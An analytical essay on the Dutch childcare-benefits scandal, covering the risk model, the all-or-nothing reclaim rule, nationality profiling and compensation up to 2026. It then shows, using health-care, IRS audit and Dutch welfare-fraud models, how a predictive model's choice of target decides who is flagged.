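In late 2019 officials described to an advisory committee the 1,000 childcare-benefit applications with the highest risk scores. These applications came disproportionately from parents who lived in urban areas, were not Dutch citizens, had no partner and had a family income below €20,000. The parents also tended to have several children in childcare, for many hours and far from home.

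Part of the explanation is that low-income families receive the largest benefits, as the state secretary pointed out. But the model also counted low income more than once. In addition to income, it used the size of the parents' own contribution, because reviewers had found more errors where that contribution was small. A small contribution usually means a low income, so the second indicator largely repeated the first.

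A follow-up letter, Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022), compared the about 79,000 people whom the model had sent for review across both benefits between 2014 and 2019 with all recipients. Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch citizenship were again over-represented. An accurate model would also have selected more people from these groups if reviewers really did find more errors among them, so the over-representation does not prove that the model predicted badly. But the errors reviewers found included missing and mislaid documents, so the model could have predicted errors accurately while selecting people who owed nothing.

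### What the reviewer saw

Reviewers saw neither the score nor the reason for it. They compared each application they received with the legal requirements and asked the parent for documents if something looked wrong.

Hiding the score may have stopped some reviewers from assuming the worst about a parent who scored 0.95. It also prevented them from checking whatever had raised the score with a quick question, such as whether the nursery really was 40 kilometres away, and from noticing that an indicator kept flagging the wrong people. The state secretary later wrote that any future system would need proper feedback between reviewers and data specialists.

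A review delayed the first payment on a new application, sometimes by several months, which could put a family in financial difficulty. When existing recipients asked for an increase, Toeslagen kept paying the old amount during the review and withheld only the increase. Amnesty International writes that selection by the model suspended a parent's benefit, which is right for new applications but not for requests for an increase.

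### How parents came under suspicion

The model accounts for only some of the victims. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024) summarises a data analysis that Toeslagen published in January 2024. The model had selected almost 93,000 applications from more than 80,000 people, including the roughly 26,000 for childcare. Reviewers reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of cases. That rate doesn't show how accurate the model was, because a reviewer could change the amount just because a payment was unproved.

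About 5,500 of the people the model selected had also been officially recognised as victims of the scandal. The government has compensated about 44,000 parents in all, so the model had selected roughly one in eight of them. The true share may be somewhat higher, because officials were still recognising victims after the count. Even so, most of the compensated parents seem to have come under suspicion in some other way.

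One way parents came under suspicion was through group investigations. In 2013 the tax office set up a team called the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF) to look for people who organised benefit fraud on behalf of others, and it often focused on childcare agencies. An investigation might begin with a tip about inconsistencies in a childminder's hours, or with many parents' accounts logging in from one internet address. Officials then gathered data on all the applicants connected with the tip. In one case, Amnesty International reports, an alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality led to an investigation of all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. The case that the National Ombudsman criticised in 2017 involved 232 families. The total number of parents who came under suspicion this way is unclear.

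Parents could also end up on the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), a blacklist in which the tax office recorded signs of possible fraud until it shut the list down in February 2020. DutchNews.nl's *Tax office singled out low income households for extra fraud checks* reports that ministers told parliament about some 270,000 people whom the office had marked as potential frauds without evidence or a chance to defend themselves. This figure appears to refer to the blacklist, which covered all kinds of taxpayers. Nobody seems to know how many parents lost childcare benefit because they were on it.

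These routes overlapped. In the April 2022 Tweede Kamer letter, the state secretary admitted that officials had passed the model's scores to the team that helped start group investigations. Parliament had been told the opposite four months earlier. Toeslagen also selected some parents simply because their benefit was large. A reviewer could also mark someone for "deviant treatment", after which every change that person reported went to a human reviewer.

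### The same treatment by every route

If parents were treated more harshly because the model had selected them, their files should differ from those of parents selected in other ways. Toeslagen's 2024 study tested this by comparing 1,200 files selected by the model with 1,200 others. In each group, half the files were for childcare benefit and half for rent benefit. The childcare files in the comparison group belonged to parents whom Toeslagen had checked because their benefit was large. Employees who had never handled the model's cases recorded what had happened in each file, and two outside professors reviewed the method.

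| Childcare files | Selected by the model | Selected for a large benefit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Files examined | 600 | 600 |
| Reviewer asked for documents | 448 | 499 |
| Parent's reply was missing or incomplete | 221 | 197 |
| Reviewer then sent a reminder | 71 | 14 |
| Parent objected or asked for a revision | 67 | 81 |
| Toeslagen accepted the objection or request | 46 | 51 |
| Reviewer marked the parent for "deviant treatment" | 233 | 186 |

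The study found no sign that parents selected by the model fared worse than the others, but both groups fared badly. When a parent failed to reply in full, reviewers sent a reminder in only a third of the model's cases and 7% of the others. However, parents selected by the model were more likely to get the "deviant treatment" mark. Parents who challenged a decision won about two times in three, but few did. Across both benefits, the model's 93,000 selections led to only 3,700 objections.

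In some cases, Toeslagen broke the law by not sending a reminder. It was supposed to ask parents for documents, send a reminder if it received no full reply, and stop the benefit only after the deadline in the reminder had passed. For some kinds of case, it used a "stop-reminder letter", which reminded parents and stopped their benefit at the same time.

By design, the study did not assess whether any decision was right. Its sample contained fixed numbers of cases in which benefits were reduced, stopped, left unchanged or increased, so its percentages do not describe everyone the model selected. The comparison group for rent also proved unsuitable. Despite these limits, the childcare result is useful because it shows that once a check began, the model made little difference to the outcome. Reviewers applied the same strict rules however a file had been selected.

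### All or nothing

Until the end of 2019, reviewers could stop and reclaim the childcare benefit if some information was missing or if parents had not paid a small part of their own contribution. According to Amnesty International, a missing signature on the childcare contract could be enough. Toeslagen interpreted the law to mean that parents who did not meet every condition had no right to any benefit, and the highest administrative court long upheld this interpretation.

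Suppose a family's childcare costs €12,500 in a year and the state covers 80%. The family receives €10,000 and must pay the other €2,500 itself. At the end of the year it can prove that it paid the nursery €12,200 but has no proof for the other €300. Under a proportional rule, Toeslagen would reduce the benefit to 80% of €12,200, or €9,760, and reclaim €240. Under the all-or-nothing rule it reclaims the full €10,000, although nobody disputes that the children were in care and that the nursery received nearly all of its money.

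The rule was harshest for the families with the lowest incomes. The next table compares three invented families who have the same childcare costs and lack evidence for the same €300.

| Family income | Share covered | Benefit received | Proportional reclaim | All-or-nothing reclaim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 96% | €12,000 | €288 | €12,000 |
| Middle | 80% | €10,000 | €240 | €10,000 |
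| High | 33.3% | €4,167 | €100 | €4,167 |

Many of the families with the highest risk scores had incomes below €20,000. Such a family would owe more than half its annual income for the same missing evidence that costs a well-off family €4,167.

Parents had the burden of proof, but many did not know what they had to prove. According to Amnesty International, parents who asked which document was missing or which information was wrong often got no answer. Not every correction took away the entire benefit, but among the childcare applications the model selected, the average reclaim was 45% of the benefit.

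The tax office told journalists that it had included income in the model to protect low-income households from having to repay large sums. This would have been sensible under a proportional rule. A reviewer would have found the low-income family's missing €300 early, reduced the benefit by €288 and perhaps helped the family keep better records. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the same check could create a €12,000 debt, so a model that was better at finding small errors would have caused more of these debts. The state secretary conceded in the 2021 Tweede Kamer letter that checks meant to prevent large reclaims had often caused them, because a small error could have large consequences.

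### "Intent or gross negligence"

Toeslagen could also give a parent the label "intent or gross negligence", which meant that the parent had supplied wrong information deliberately or very carelessly. A parent with this label could not get a payment plan and had to repay the whole debt at once.

In practice the label often depended on the size of the debt. Amnesty International, drawing on the parliamentary inquiry, reports that parents already marked as frauds were given the label automatically if they had to repay more than €3,000 or had received more than €10,000 in a year. Officials used the €3,000 threshold to process thousands of payment-plan requests faster.

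The two rules made each other worse. The all-or-nothing rule turned €300 of unproved costs into a €10,000 debt for the middle-income family in the example, and officials could then treat the size of that debt as a sign of dishonesty. Under a proportional rule, the family would have owed €240, and its debt would have reached €3,000 only if it had left €3,750 of costs unproved. The families with the least money were also the most likely to need instalments.

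Toeslagen's own figures suggest that the label measured the size of debts better than intent. Of the 26,054 childcare applications that the model selected, 3,085 (about 12%) led to the label, compared with 612 of 66,828 rent-benefit applications (less than 1%). Reviewers corrected a similar share of both kinds of application, so childcare claimants would have to be about 13 times as likely to be dishonest or reckless to explain the gap. A simpler explanation is that childcare debts were larger and, for some periods, any debt above a certain amount brought the label. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* also suggests this explanation.

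### Nationality

The data protection authority found that Toeslagen had broken the law in three ways:

- It kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, which it did not need.
- It used Dutch citizenship as an indicator in the model.
- It used applicants' nationality to look for organised fraud.

The authority judged the second and third practices discriminatory as well as unlawful. In a 2017 statement to the authority, Toeslagen denied using nationality to select people for checks, but its director withdrew that denial two years later.

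Toeslagen had a reason to record nationality, because people who are not Dutch can claim the benefit only if they live in the country lawfully. But the model used citizenship as an indicator, a much cruder measure than lawful residence, and so raised the score of every foreign parent with a valid residence permit. Employees had included citizenship partly because of a recent fraud involving Bulgarians and partly because, in their experience, foreign applicants made more mistakes.

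As the model received more examples of correct applications from foreigners, the indicator lost its predictive value, and Toeslagen removed it from the childcare model in October 2018, after five years of use. The state secretary later reported that another indicator, the age of a person's citizen service number, was also linked to nationality. According to its documentation, this indicator was meant to show how long someone had been in the Netherlands.

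The model ignored second nationalities and scored anyone with a Dutch passport as Dutch. Some accounts are wrong about whom the indicator affected. Bouwmeester (2023), for example, writes in *System failure in the digital welfare state* that the algorithm disproportionately targeted ethnic minorities with a second nationality. However, officials investigating organised fraud did ask for lists that included second nationalities.

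In December 2021 the data protection authority fined the finance ministry €2.75 million over the use of nationality. In April 2022 it fined the ministry a further €3.7 million over the blacklist.

Amnesty International went further than the authority and called the model racial profiling. It argued that using citizenship as a risk factor revealed an assumption that people of some nationalities were more likely to commit fraud. It also criticised the model as a "black box", because the reviewers who acted on its selections could not see the reasons for them. The tax office replied in general terms that the model looked for inaccurate applications, not fraud. Amnesty answered that the office's own 2016 policy documents described such checks as a way to identify both error and abuse.

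The argument that profiling affected who was selected is strong, since the model raised or lowered people's risk scores for their citizenship alone. Amnesty worked from official documents, parliamentary debates and press reports. It did not examine the model or a sample of parents' files, so it cannot show how many parents lost money because of the nationality indicator. It also stated that it was not attributing all the harm to discrimination. Removing the indicator would have changed which parents faced the all-or-nothing repayment rule without changing the rule's effects.

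### Debt and family breakdown

Many parents had to repay tens of thousands of euros, according to Bouwmeester, and fines could equal the full amount of the alleged fraud. But fines were rare among the parents the model selected, with only 136 for the 26,054 childcare applications, so for most families the harm came from having to repay the benefit.

The parliamentary inquiry and Dutch newspapers collected accounts of what followed, and Amnesty International summarises them. Parents lost their jobs or could not pay the rent or mortgage, and some had to leave their homes. Others became ill or divorced. These accounts show how the debts did harm, but not what share of families suffered each kind of harm. Toeslagen's file study could not provide those shares either, because it covered only consequences that appeared in the department's own records.

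Some of the families also had children taken into care. A committee led by Mariëtte Hamer investigated these removals in its report *Erfenis van onrecht* ("Legacy of injustice"), and the government responded in June 2025. A progress letter of September 2026, 1848.nl's *Voortgang Uithuisplaatsingen Kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire (UHP KOT)* (2026), describes how state interventions in these families' lives accumulated, starting with the wrongful demands for repayment.

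It is hard to say how many child removals the debts caused. Single parents on low incomes were over-represented among the families Toeslagen checked, and such families may have more contact with child protection services anyway. Counting all removals among affected families would therefore overstate the effect. Comparing them with similar families who were not asked to repay benefits would be fairer, but could still miss cases in which debt turned a manageable problem into a crisis.

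### Who counts as a victim

Estimates of the number of victims have varied widely:

- The government expected several thousand when it decided to pay compensation in 2020.
- Bouwmeester, citing the parliamentary inquiry, gives an estimate of 26,000 parents wrongly treated as deliberate frauds. (The resemblance to the 26,000 or so childcare applications selected by the model is a coincidence.)
- More than 68,000 people came forward as possible victims.
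- About 44,000 received compensation, usually at least €30,000 each.

In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 were not victims. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises the investigation, which relied on seven people closely involved in the compensation scheme and on internal emails and memos.

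The dispute is about a "stop letter". If Toeslagen had stopped a parent's benefit without first sending such a letter, the parent had no chance to show that the claim was honest. The government decided to treat a missing letter as evidence that Toeslagen had been biased against the parent, which entitled the parent to compensation. But according to NRC's sources, many parents who qualified on this ground had received a letter. Toeslagen had a record of the letters it sent, but successive state secretaries who knew of the record blocked its use. Earlier in 2026 the government's audit service concluded that there was no doubt about the record's accuracy.

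The finance ministry did not explicitly deny the report. It replied that nobody could draw a well-founded conclusion about the number without reassessing every file. It said that when the compensation scheme began, many people assumed the record of letters was incomplete, so the government chose to believe parents who said they had received nothing.

That choice was understandable after years of Toeslagen disbelieving parents and mislaying their documents, but it became hard to defend once officials warned that many of the claims conflicted with the record. The audit service's finding supports NRC's account of the letters, though not necessarily its figure of 20,000, which rests on insiders' judgement. If that figure is right, the state paid at least €600 million to people who did not qualify, and at most 24,000 of those compensated were real victims, close to the earlier estimate of 26,000.

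Receiving a letter also does not prove that a parent was treated fairly. A parent could receive one, reply with nearly all the right documents and still lose the whole benefit. Some of the 20,000 might therefore have had a claim on other grounds, although NRC's sources evidently think not. Toeslagen's file study found few reminders, but it does not settle the matter either, because its reviewers counted what they saw in case files and may not have consulted the separate record of letters.

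Like the rule it was meant to make up for, the compensation scheme could let a single fact about paperwork decide the outcome, in this case whether someone received a large fixed sum. The errors favoured parents, but Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports that the wrongly compensated cases had delayed help for people who really had suffered. The government does not plan to reclaim the money or to work out how much it paid by mistake.

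### Redress in 2026

Officials had finished nearly all the full assessments of parents' cases by the start of 2026, according to the government's September progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026* (1848.nl, 2026). The remaining work mostly concerns parents whose losses exceed what they have already received. These parents can enter their losses on MijnHerstel, a government website that opened last winter, or tell their story to the Stichting Gelijkwaardig Herstel (SGH), a foundation that then sets an amount.

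Four in five parents choose the foundation, although the website is faster. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that parents can expect an offer through the website after about a month, while the foundation takes three times as long. Parents may also have to wait before the foundation's process starts. In *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen*, Moinat (2026), a member of parliament, cited a newspaper report that the wait had reached 180 days.

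The government wants to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027. The foundation completes about 300 cases a month, but Sandra Palmen, the state secretary responsible for redress, says it needs to complete at least 675. At the September pace, it would complete fewer than 5,000 cases by the deadline, while the target requires more than 10,000. Palmen has appointed a task force to speed up the work. Enneking (2026) reports in *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* that the government also sent parliament a bill in October that clarifies the steps, deadlines and support for parents who get help from their municipality.

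The state may now be liable to more than the parents. On 25 November 2026, the district court in The Hague published a ruling that the state is liable for harm suffered by the children of an affected parent, in a case the children brought themselves. On 3 December, three members of parliament questioned the government about the judgment (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

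## Predicting the wrong thing: how the choice of target decides who is flagged

The Dutch childcare model was trained to predict a reviewer's verdict, which sometimes reflected nothing worse than a missing document. Other predictive models have the same weakness because they can learn only from recorded outcomes, and a model can predict those outcomes very accurately and still flag the wrong people.

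### When fraud is rare

Even a model with a good target can flag mostly honest people when fraud is rare. Suppose an agency receives 100,000 benefit claims, 2% of them fraudulent, and uses a model that catches 80% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 10% of the honest ones. The model would flag 1,600 fraudulent claims and 9,800 honest ones.

- Of the 2,000 fraudulent claims, the model flags 1,600.
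- Of the 98,000 honest claims, it flags 9,800.
- It therefore flags 11,400 claims, of which 14% are fraudulent.

The other 86% are false positives, and there is no bug to fix. Honest claims outnumber frauds by 49 to 1, so a modest error rate among the honest produces far more flags than a high success rate among the frauds. Statisticians call the share of frauds among all claims the base rate. If *p* is the base rate, *s* the share of frauds that the model catches and *f* the share of honest claims that it flags, then:

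hit rate = *sp* ÷ (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The same model gives very different hit rates as the base rate changes.

| Base rate of fraud | Frauds flagged | Honest claims flagged | Hit rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 400 | 9,950 | 4% |
| 2% | 1,600 | 9,800 | 14% |
| 10% | 8,000 | 9,000 | 47% |
| 50% | 40,000 | 5,000 | 89% |

A supplier who tests the model on a file made up half of known frauds can truthfully report the 89% in the last row, but when the agency uses the model, only 14% of the claims it flags will be fraudulent. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, because the model classifies 89.8% of the claims correctly, while a program that never flagged anyone would classify 98% correctly.

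The model is still useful. If staff can read 11,400 files, they would find about 228 frauds by choosing files at random and 1,600 by using the model. A flag is a good reason to open a file, but it does not justify stopping a payment, because six out of seven flagged claimants have done nothing wrong.

### Cost in place of illness

The best-known study of a badly chosen target, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), examined a widely used commercial tool in American hospitals. Government agencies develop and use similar tools, according to the paper. Hospitals run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses extra appointments and the attention of dedicated nurses. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software such as this to decide who should get one.

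The tool uses a year of a patient's insurance claims to predict the cost of their care the following year. It does not use race. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

The researchers had the scores, later costs and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The tool predicted costs well for both groups. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. At any given score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

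Cost and illness came apart because the health system spends less on Black patients who are equally ill. With the same number of chronic conditions, a Black patient generated $1,801 less in costs per year. Black patients had less planned surgery and specialist care, and more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues point to practical barriers such as transport and work, to distrust of the health system, and to the way doctors perceive and treat Black patients. Whatever the mix of causes, an accurate forecast of cost was bound to rank sick Black patients too low. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide to AI for clinicians, puts the diagnosis in a sentence: "Mathematics worked as designed; the label was the problem." ("Label" is the usual word in machine learning for the recorded value of the target.)

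To test how much the target mattered, the researchers trained new models on the same hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk 3% when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of chronic conditions that flared up that year. The model trained on chronic conditions was somewhat worse at predicting cost. Its top 3% of patients accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for the cost model's top 3%.

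People often cite a larger figure from the same paper instead of this result. To estimate the effect of removing the bias, a simulation replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase measures the size of the gap, and no hospital could reach 46.5% just by retraining the tool on a better target.

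Doctors made the final decision for most patients and could in principle have corrected the scores, but they did so only slightly. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had drawn patients at random from each band of the score, and 26.9% if doctors had picked the patients with the worst predicted health within each band.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined predicted cost with predicted health. NIHCM's *Can We Improve Racial Equity When Targeting Care Management Programs* reports that this reduced bias by 84%, while Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports 86%.

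The programmes exist partly to save money, but Obermeyer and colleagues argue that total cost is a poor target even for a hospital that cares only about its budget, because care management saves money by preventing emergencies and raises spending on things like primary care. They accept that a manufacturer could reasonably expect the most expensive patients to benefit most. I find their argument persuasive as far as it goes, but a count of chronic conditions is a proxy too. A hospital wants to know how much each patient would gain from a place, and the sickest patients may not gain the most.

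Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) later showed, in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, that giving a model more information can make it worse when its target is cost. Using a synthetic copy of the same hospital data, they trained two models to predict cost, one on 150 predictors, including past spending and demographics, and the other on only the 128 that described current health. Whatever the number of places in the programme, the smaller model selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and it also selected more Black patients.

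They explain the effect with an example from policing. Two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person is more likely to be arrested again but has probably committed fewer offences, since it takes fewer offences to build up the same record where there are more police. If living there has little effect on behaviour, adding the neighbourhood to a model improves its forecast of arrests but worsens its forecast of crime.

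Let *Y* be the true outcome, *Y′* the proxy, *Z* the extra piece of information and *X* everything else the model uses. If the prediction is linear in *Z* and, among people with the same *X*, *Z* is correlated with *Y* and *Y′* in opposite directions, then leaving *Z* out predicts *Y* at least as well as including it. If *Y′* differs from *Y* only by random noise, the usual advice holds and more information helps. But an agency can't check the correlation with *Y* if it has never recorded *Y*.

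*Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) finds that cost, as a proxy for illness, has substantially different error rates for patients who were in the programme and those who were not. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* compares Black and White patients using a measure of how easily a model can learn from each group's data. Among high-risk patients, the groups differed clearly when the target was cost, but showed no detectable difference when it was chronic conditions. Among lower-risk patients, a difference remained even with the better target.

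### Catching errors or recovering money

Tax audits show the same effect inside a government. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can audit well under 1% of individual returns, and since the 1970s it has helped choose them with models that have traditionally predicted whether a return is wrong. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) examines what would happen if a model instead predicted how much tax was underpaid.

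A model that predicts the chance of an error can rank tax returns in the opposite order from a model that predicts the expected dollar amount of the error. Suppose one return has a 95% chance of a $2,000 error and another has a 50% chance of a $40,000 error. The first model ranks the $2,000 return higher, while the second ranks the $40,000 return higher because its expected error is $20,000, compared with $1,900 for the other.

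The researchers had about 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers from 2010 to 2014. Random audits matter because ordinary ones reveal errors only among people the agency already suspected. The team trained several models on part of the data and used each to select 0.644% of taxpayers, equivalent to about 1.1 million audits a year. They counted an audit as a hit if it found more than $200 of unreported tax.

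| How the model chose | Hit rate | Tax found per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple model of whether a return is wrong, similar to the IRS's traditional approach | 87.2% | $6.07 billion |
| More flexible model of whether a return is wrong | 96.5% | $3.05 billion |
| Flexible model of how much tax is missing | 76.7% | $10.22 billion |
| Perfect knowledge of the missing amounts | 100% | $29.40 billion |

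The model with the highest hit rate found the least money. It mostly selected people with lower-middle and middle incomes and nobody from the top 20% of earners, although in the random audits misreporting was most frequent, and the average amount largest, at the top. Errors on simpler returns are easier to predict, and a target that counts a $300 error the same as a $300,000 one does not reward a model for finding the harder cases.

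Changing the target also worked better than keeping the old target and adding a fairness rule. When the researchers forced the flexible error-finding model towards equal error rates across income groups, the tax it found fell to $0.53 billion.

But targeting money puts more people who owe little or nothing through an audit. Over 1.1 million audits, the money model's hit rate of 76.7% means about 262,000 such people, compared with about 39,000 at the other model's 96.5%. Audits are stressful and take time, so an agency that put a high value on leaving honest people alone could defend the model that raises less money.

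Choosing audits to raise the most money does not always shift them towards the rich. Auditing a return from the highest income group can cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest audits, which the IRS conducts by letter. When Black and colleagues gave the models a fixed budget of $125 million and chose the audits that raised the most revenue per dollar spent, almost all the audits selected were of people with low incomes. Part of that revenue is doubtful, because the IRS treats a failure to reply as an admission. In one study, up to 75% of the mail audits of people claiming a tax credit for low earners ended against the taxpayer because the letter came back undelivered or the reply was missing or inadequate. Robodebt's designers could have counted unanswered letters as savings in the same way.

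### The racial gap in tax audits

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) found that the IRS audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighbourhoods across 148 million returns, then calculated lower and upper bounds for the gap. The study looks at the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), now the largest cash programme for low-income Americans.

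Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the EITC, and claimants face more audits, but this explains only part of the gap. Black claimants were still 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely as other claimants to be audited. The process that selects claimants for audit is largely automatic and does not use race.

Much of the gap again came from the choice of target, though this was a different choice from the one between hit rate and money. The main IRS model for these audits targeted overclaimed refundable credits (credits the government pays even to people who owe no tax) rather than missing tax of every kind. The researchers simulated both objectives, holding the audit rate for EITC claimants at about 1.45%.

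| How the audits were chosen | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual IRS audits, tax year 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted credit overclaim | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest actual credit overclaim | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted total of missing tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest actual total of missing tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Switching the target reverses the gap. The claimants who owe the most tend to have substantial business income but report so little of it that they appear poor enough for the credit, and they are disproportionately not Black. Overclaimed credits more often involve children. For example, a man who helps to support his unmarried partner's child may not be allowed to claim that child. Random audits found a wrongly claimed dependant on 26.6% of Black claimants' returns and 16.3% of others'. Elzayn and colleagues suggest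 that lower marriage rates and rules like this one together explain part of the difference.

The third row of the table shows that the choice of target explains only part of the gap. If the IRS knew exactly who had overclaimed credits, there would still be a gap, but a smaller one. The agency's predictions seem to widen it. For instance, the IRS uses birth certificates to check who may claim a child, and the certificates of children on Black taxpayers' returns are more likely to lack the father's details. The researchers also tested whether the gap came from predicting amounts instead of the chance of an error, and found no evidence that it did.

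The IRS had an administrative reason to target overclaimed credits rather than total missing tax. Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income costs about $370, against $23 for other EITC returns. Targeting total missing tax would raise the share of audits that involve these business returns from 3% to 93% and make the audits nearly ten times as expensive overall. The additional tax found would exceed the additional cost, but the agency would need more money and more experienced auditors before it collected any of that tax. Congress controls the agency's budget but did not require it to put overclaimed credits first.

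In May 2023, IRS commissioner Daniel Werfel told the Senate Finance Committee that the agency's own initial work supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers may face higher audit rates. That September, he announced a substantial cut in mail audits of EITC and similar claims. Fewer of these audits should narrow the gap between Black taxpayers and everyone else, but not necessarily among the claimants who still get audited, because that depends on what the selection model is built to predict.

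### A doubled hit rate in the Netherlands

The Netherlands Court of Audit judged tax models much more favourably in June 2019, while the childcare model was still running in another part of the same organisation. Its report, *Tax and Customs Administration books good results using risk models to check returns* (2019), examined two models that select returns for inspectors to check. A fairly simple one for VAT refunds had raised the share of checked returns with errors from 17% to 34%, which brought in about €60 million a year. The other, for personal income tax, did less well because it could not identify which part of the return to check.

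The praise for the VAT model seems deserved. With the model, inspectors found 340 faulty returns in every 1,000 checks instead of 170, and bothered 660 correct filers instead of 830. Inspectors checked the flagged returns and could correct the particular error. The auditors saw no sign of unethical profiling or of certain groups facing more checks than others.

The target was faulty because both models selected only returns that seemed to declare too little tax, so someone who had overpaid by mistake would never be selected for correction. This contradicted the tax office's policy, and the Netherlands Court of Audit recommended correcting both underpayments and overpayments. The state secretary agreed to adapt the models. A hit rate could not have exposed the problem, because overpayments that the models were not built to detect do not count as misses.

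### What counts as fraud

Choosing a target is harder for welfare-fraud models because fraud requires intent and case files mostly record errors. The agency described earlier flagged 11,400 claims and found 1,600 frauds. Suppose another 4,000 of the flagged claims contain honest mistakes. If the agency records every incorrect claim as "fraud", its hit rate rises from 14% to 49% without finding any more fraud, and a model trained on those records will learn to flag people who make mistakes on forms.

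Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to rank welfare recipients for investigation until 2021. The city trained it on the outcomes of about 12,700 past investigations, which did not separate deliberate fraud from honest mistakes. Journalists later obtained and tested the model, and reported in 2023 that being a woman, having children or struggling with Dutch could raise a person's score. A parent with poor Dutch may well be more likely to fill in a form wrongly, so the model could have predicted errors correctly and still been little help in identifying fraud.

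Many other Dutch municipalities used a cruder tool. *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores*, an investigation by journalists at Lighthouse Reports, describes the *fraudescorekaart* ("fraud scorecard"), a spreadsheet and script that more than a hundred municipalities used over two decades. It gave people points for things like working as a taxi driver or living in a poor neighbourhood, and for their level of education. People with high scores often faced extra checks, including unannounced home visits.

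The scorecard had a worse problem than a bad target, because its indicators and weights had no scientific support, many rested on subjective judgement, and nobody outside had ever validated the results. Without a test against real outcomes, a municipality could not know any of the quantities in the hit-rate formula, or therefore whether its home visits found more fraud than visits to people picked at random. Lighthouse Reports interviewed a young woman in Horst aan de Maas who filled in a reconstruction of the scorecard and got a high score, partly because of her debts. Frequent checks and home visits had harmed her mental health, but the journalists could not confirm what score the municipality had given her.

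Officials withdrew the scorecard nationally in 2020. Internal emails show they were worried about how it would look after the childcare-benefits scandal. Some municipalities kept using DPS-Matrix, other software that contained the same calculation, and four of them did not say they would stop until the journalists contacted them.

### Should governments predict at all?

Repeated trouble with targets has led some researchers to doubt the whole approach. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) define predictive optimization as the use of machine learning to predict a person's future and base a decision on the prediction, as with scores that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. They argue that the flaws of such systems recur across applications and are hard to fix with better technology, so any use should be considered illegitimate by default unless the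 developer can justify how it avoids these flaws. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they make a slightly different charge, that predictive optimization fails "on its own terms". On that view, the systems do not deliver accuracy and efficiency, so critics can object to them without rejecting those goals.

Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein had argued nearly the opposite in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018). A human official who turns people down may not know why, and can always offer a respectable reason. An algorithm's builders have to write down what it should predict and which data it should learn from. An investigator with the right access can inspect those choices, change one and see who would have been selected instead. Their argument depends on rules that force agencies and companies to keep records of these choices and open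 them to inspection.

The health-care study, which Mullainathan co-wrote, is a strong illustration of the view that algorithms are easier to correct than people. The researchers found the faulty target, replaced it and measured the improvement, and the manufacturer took part. Retraining several hundred doctors to value illness over cost, and checking the result, would have taken much longer. The study also counts against the claim that these flaws resist technical repair, at least where the records already contain a better target.

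Outsiders struggle to scrutinise these algorithms because they lack access to them. Obermeyer and colleagues say it is rare to see the inputs, objective and outcomes of a working commercial algorithm, as they did. The IRS keeps its selection methods confidential, and Elzayn and colleagues were not free to publish some of the details they saw. Journalists spent four months reconstructing the fraud scorecard and made extensive use of freedom of information laws. In each case the objective had existed in writing for years before anyone outside could criticise it.

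More fundamentally, a better prediction may not be what a decision needs. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) sets out the limits of treating decisions about people as isolated prediction tasks, and argues for designing and judging the systems as interventions. A hospital should then ask how a care programme affects the patients it admits, and a welfare office how home visits affect the people it visits, including the honest ones, since a hit rate measures neither effect.

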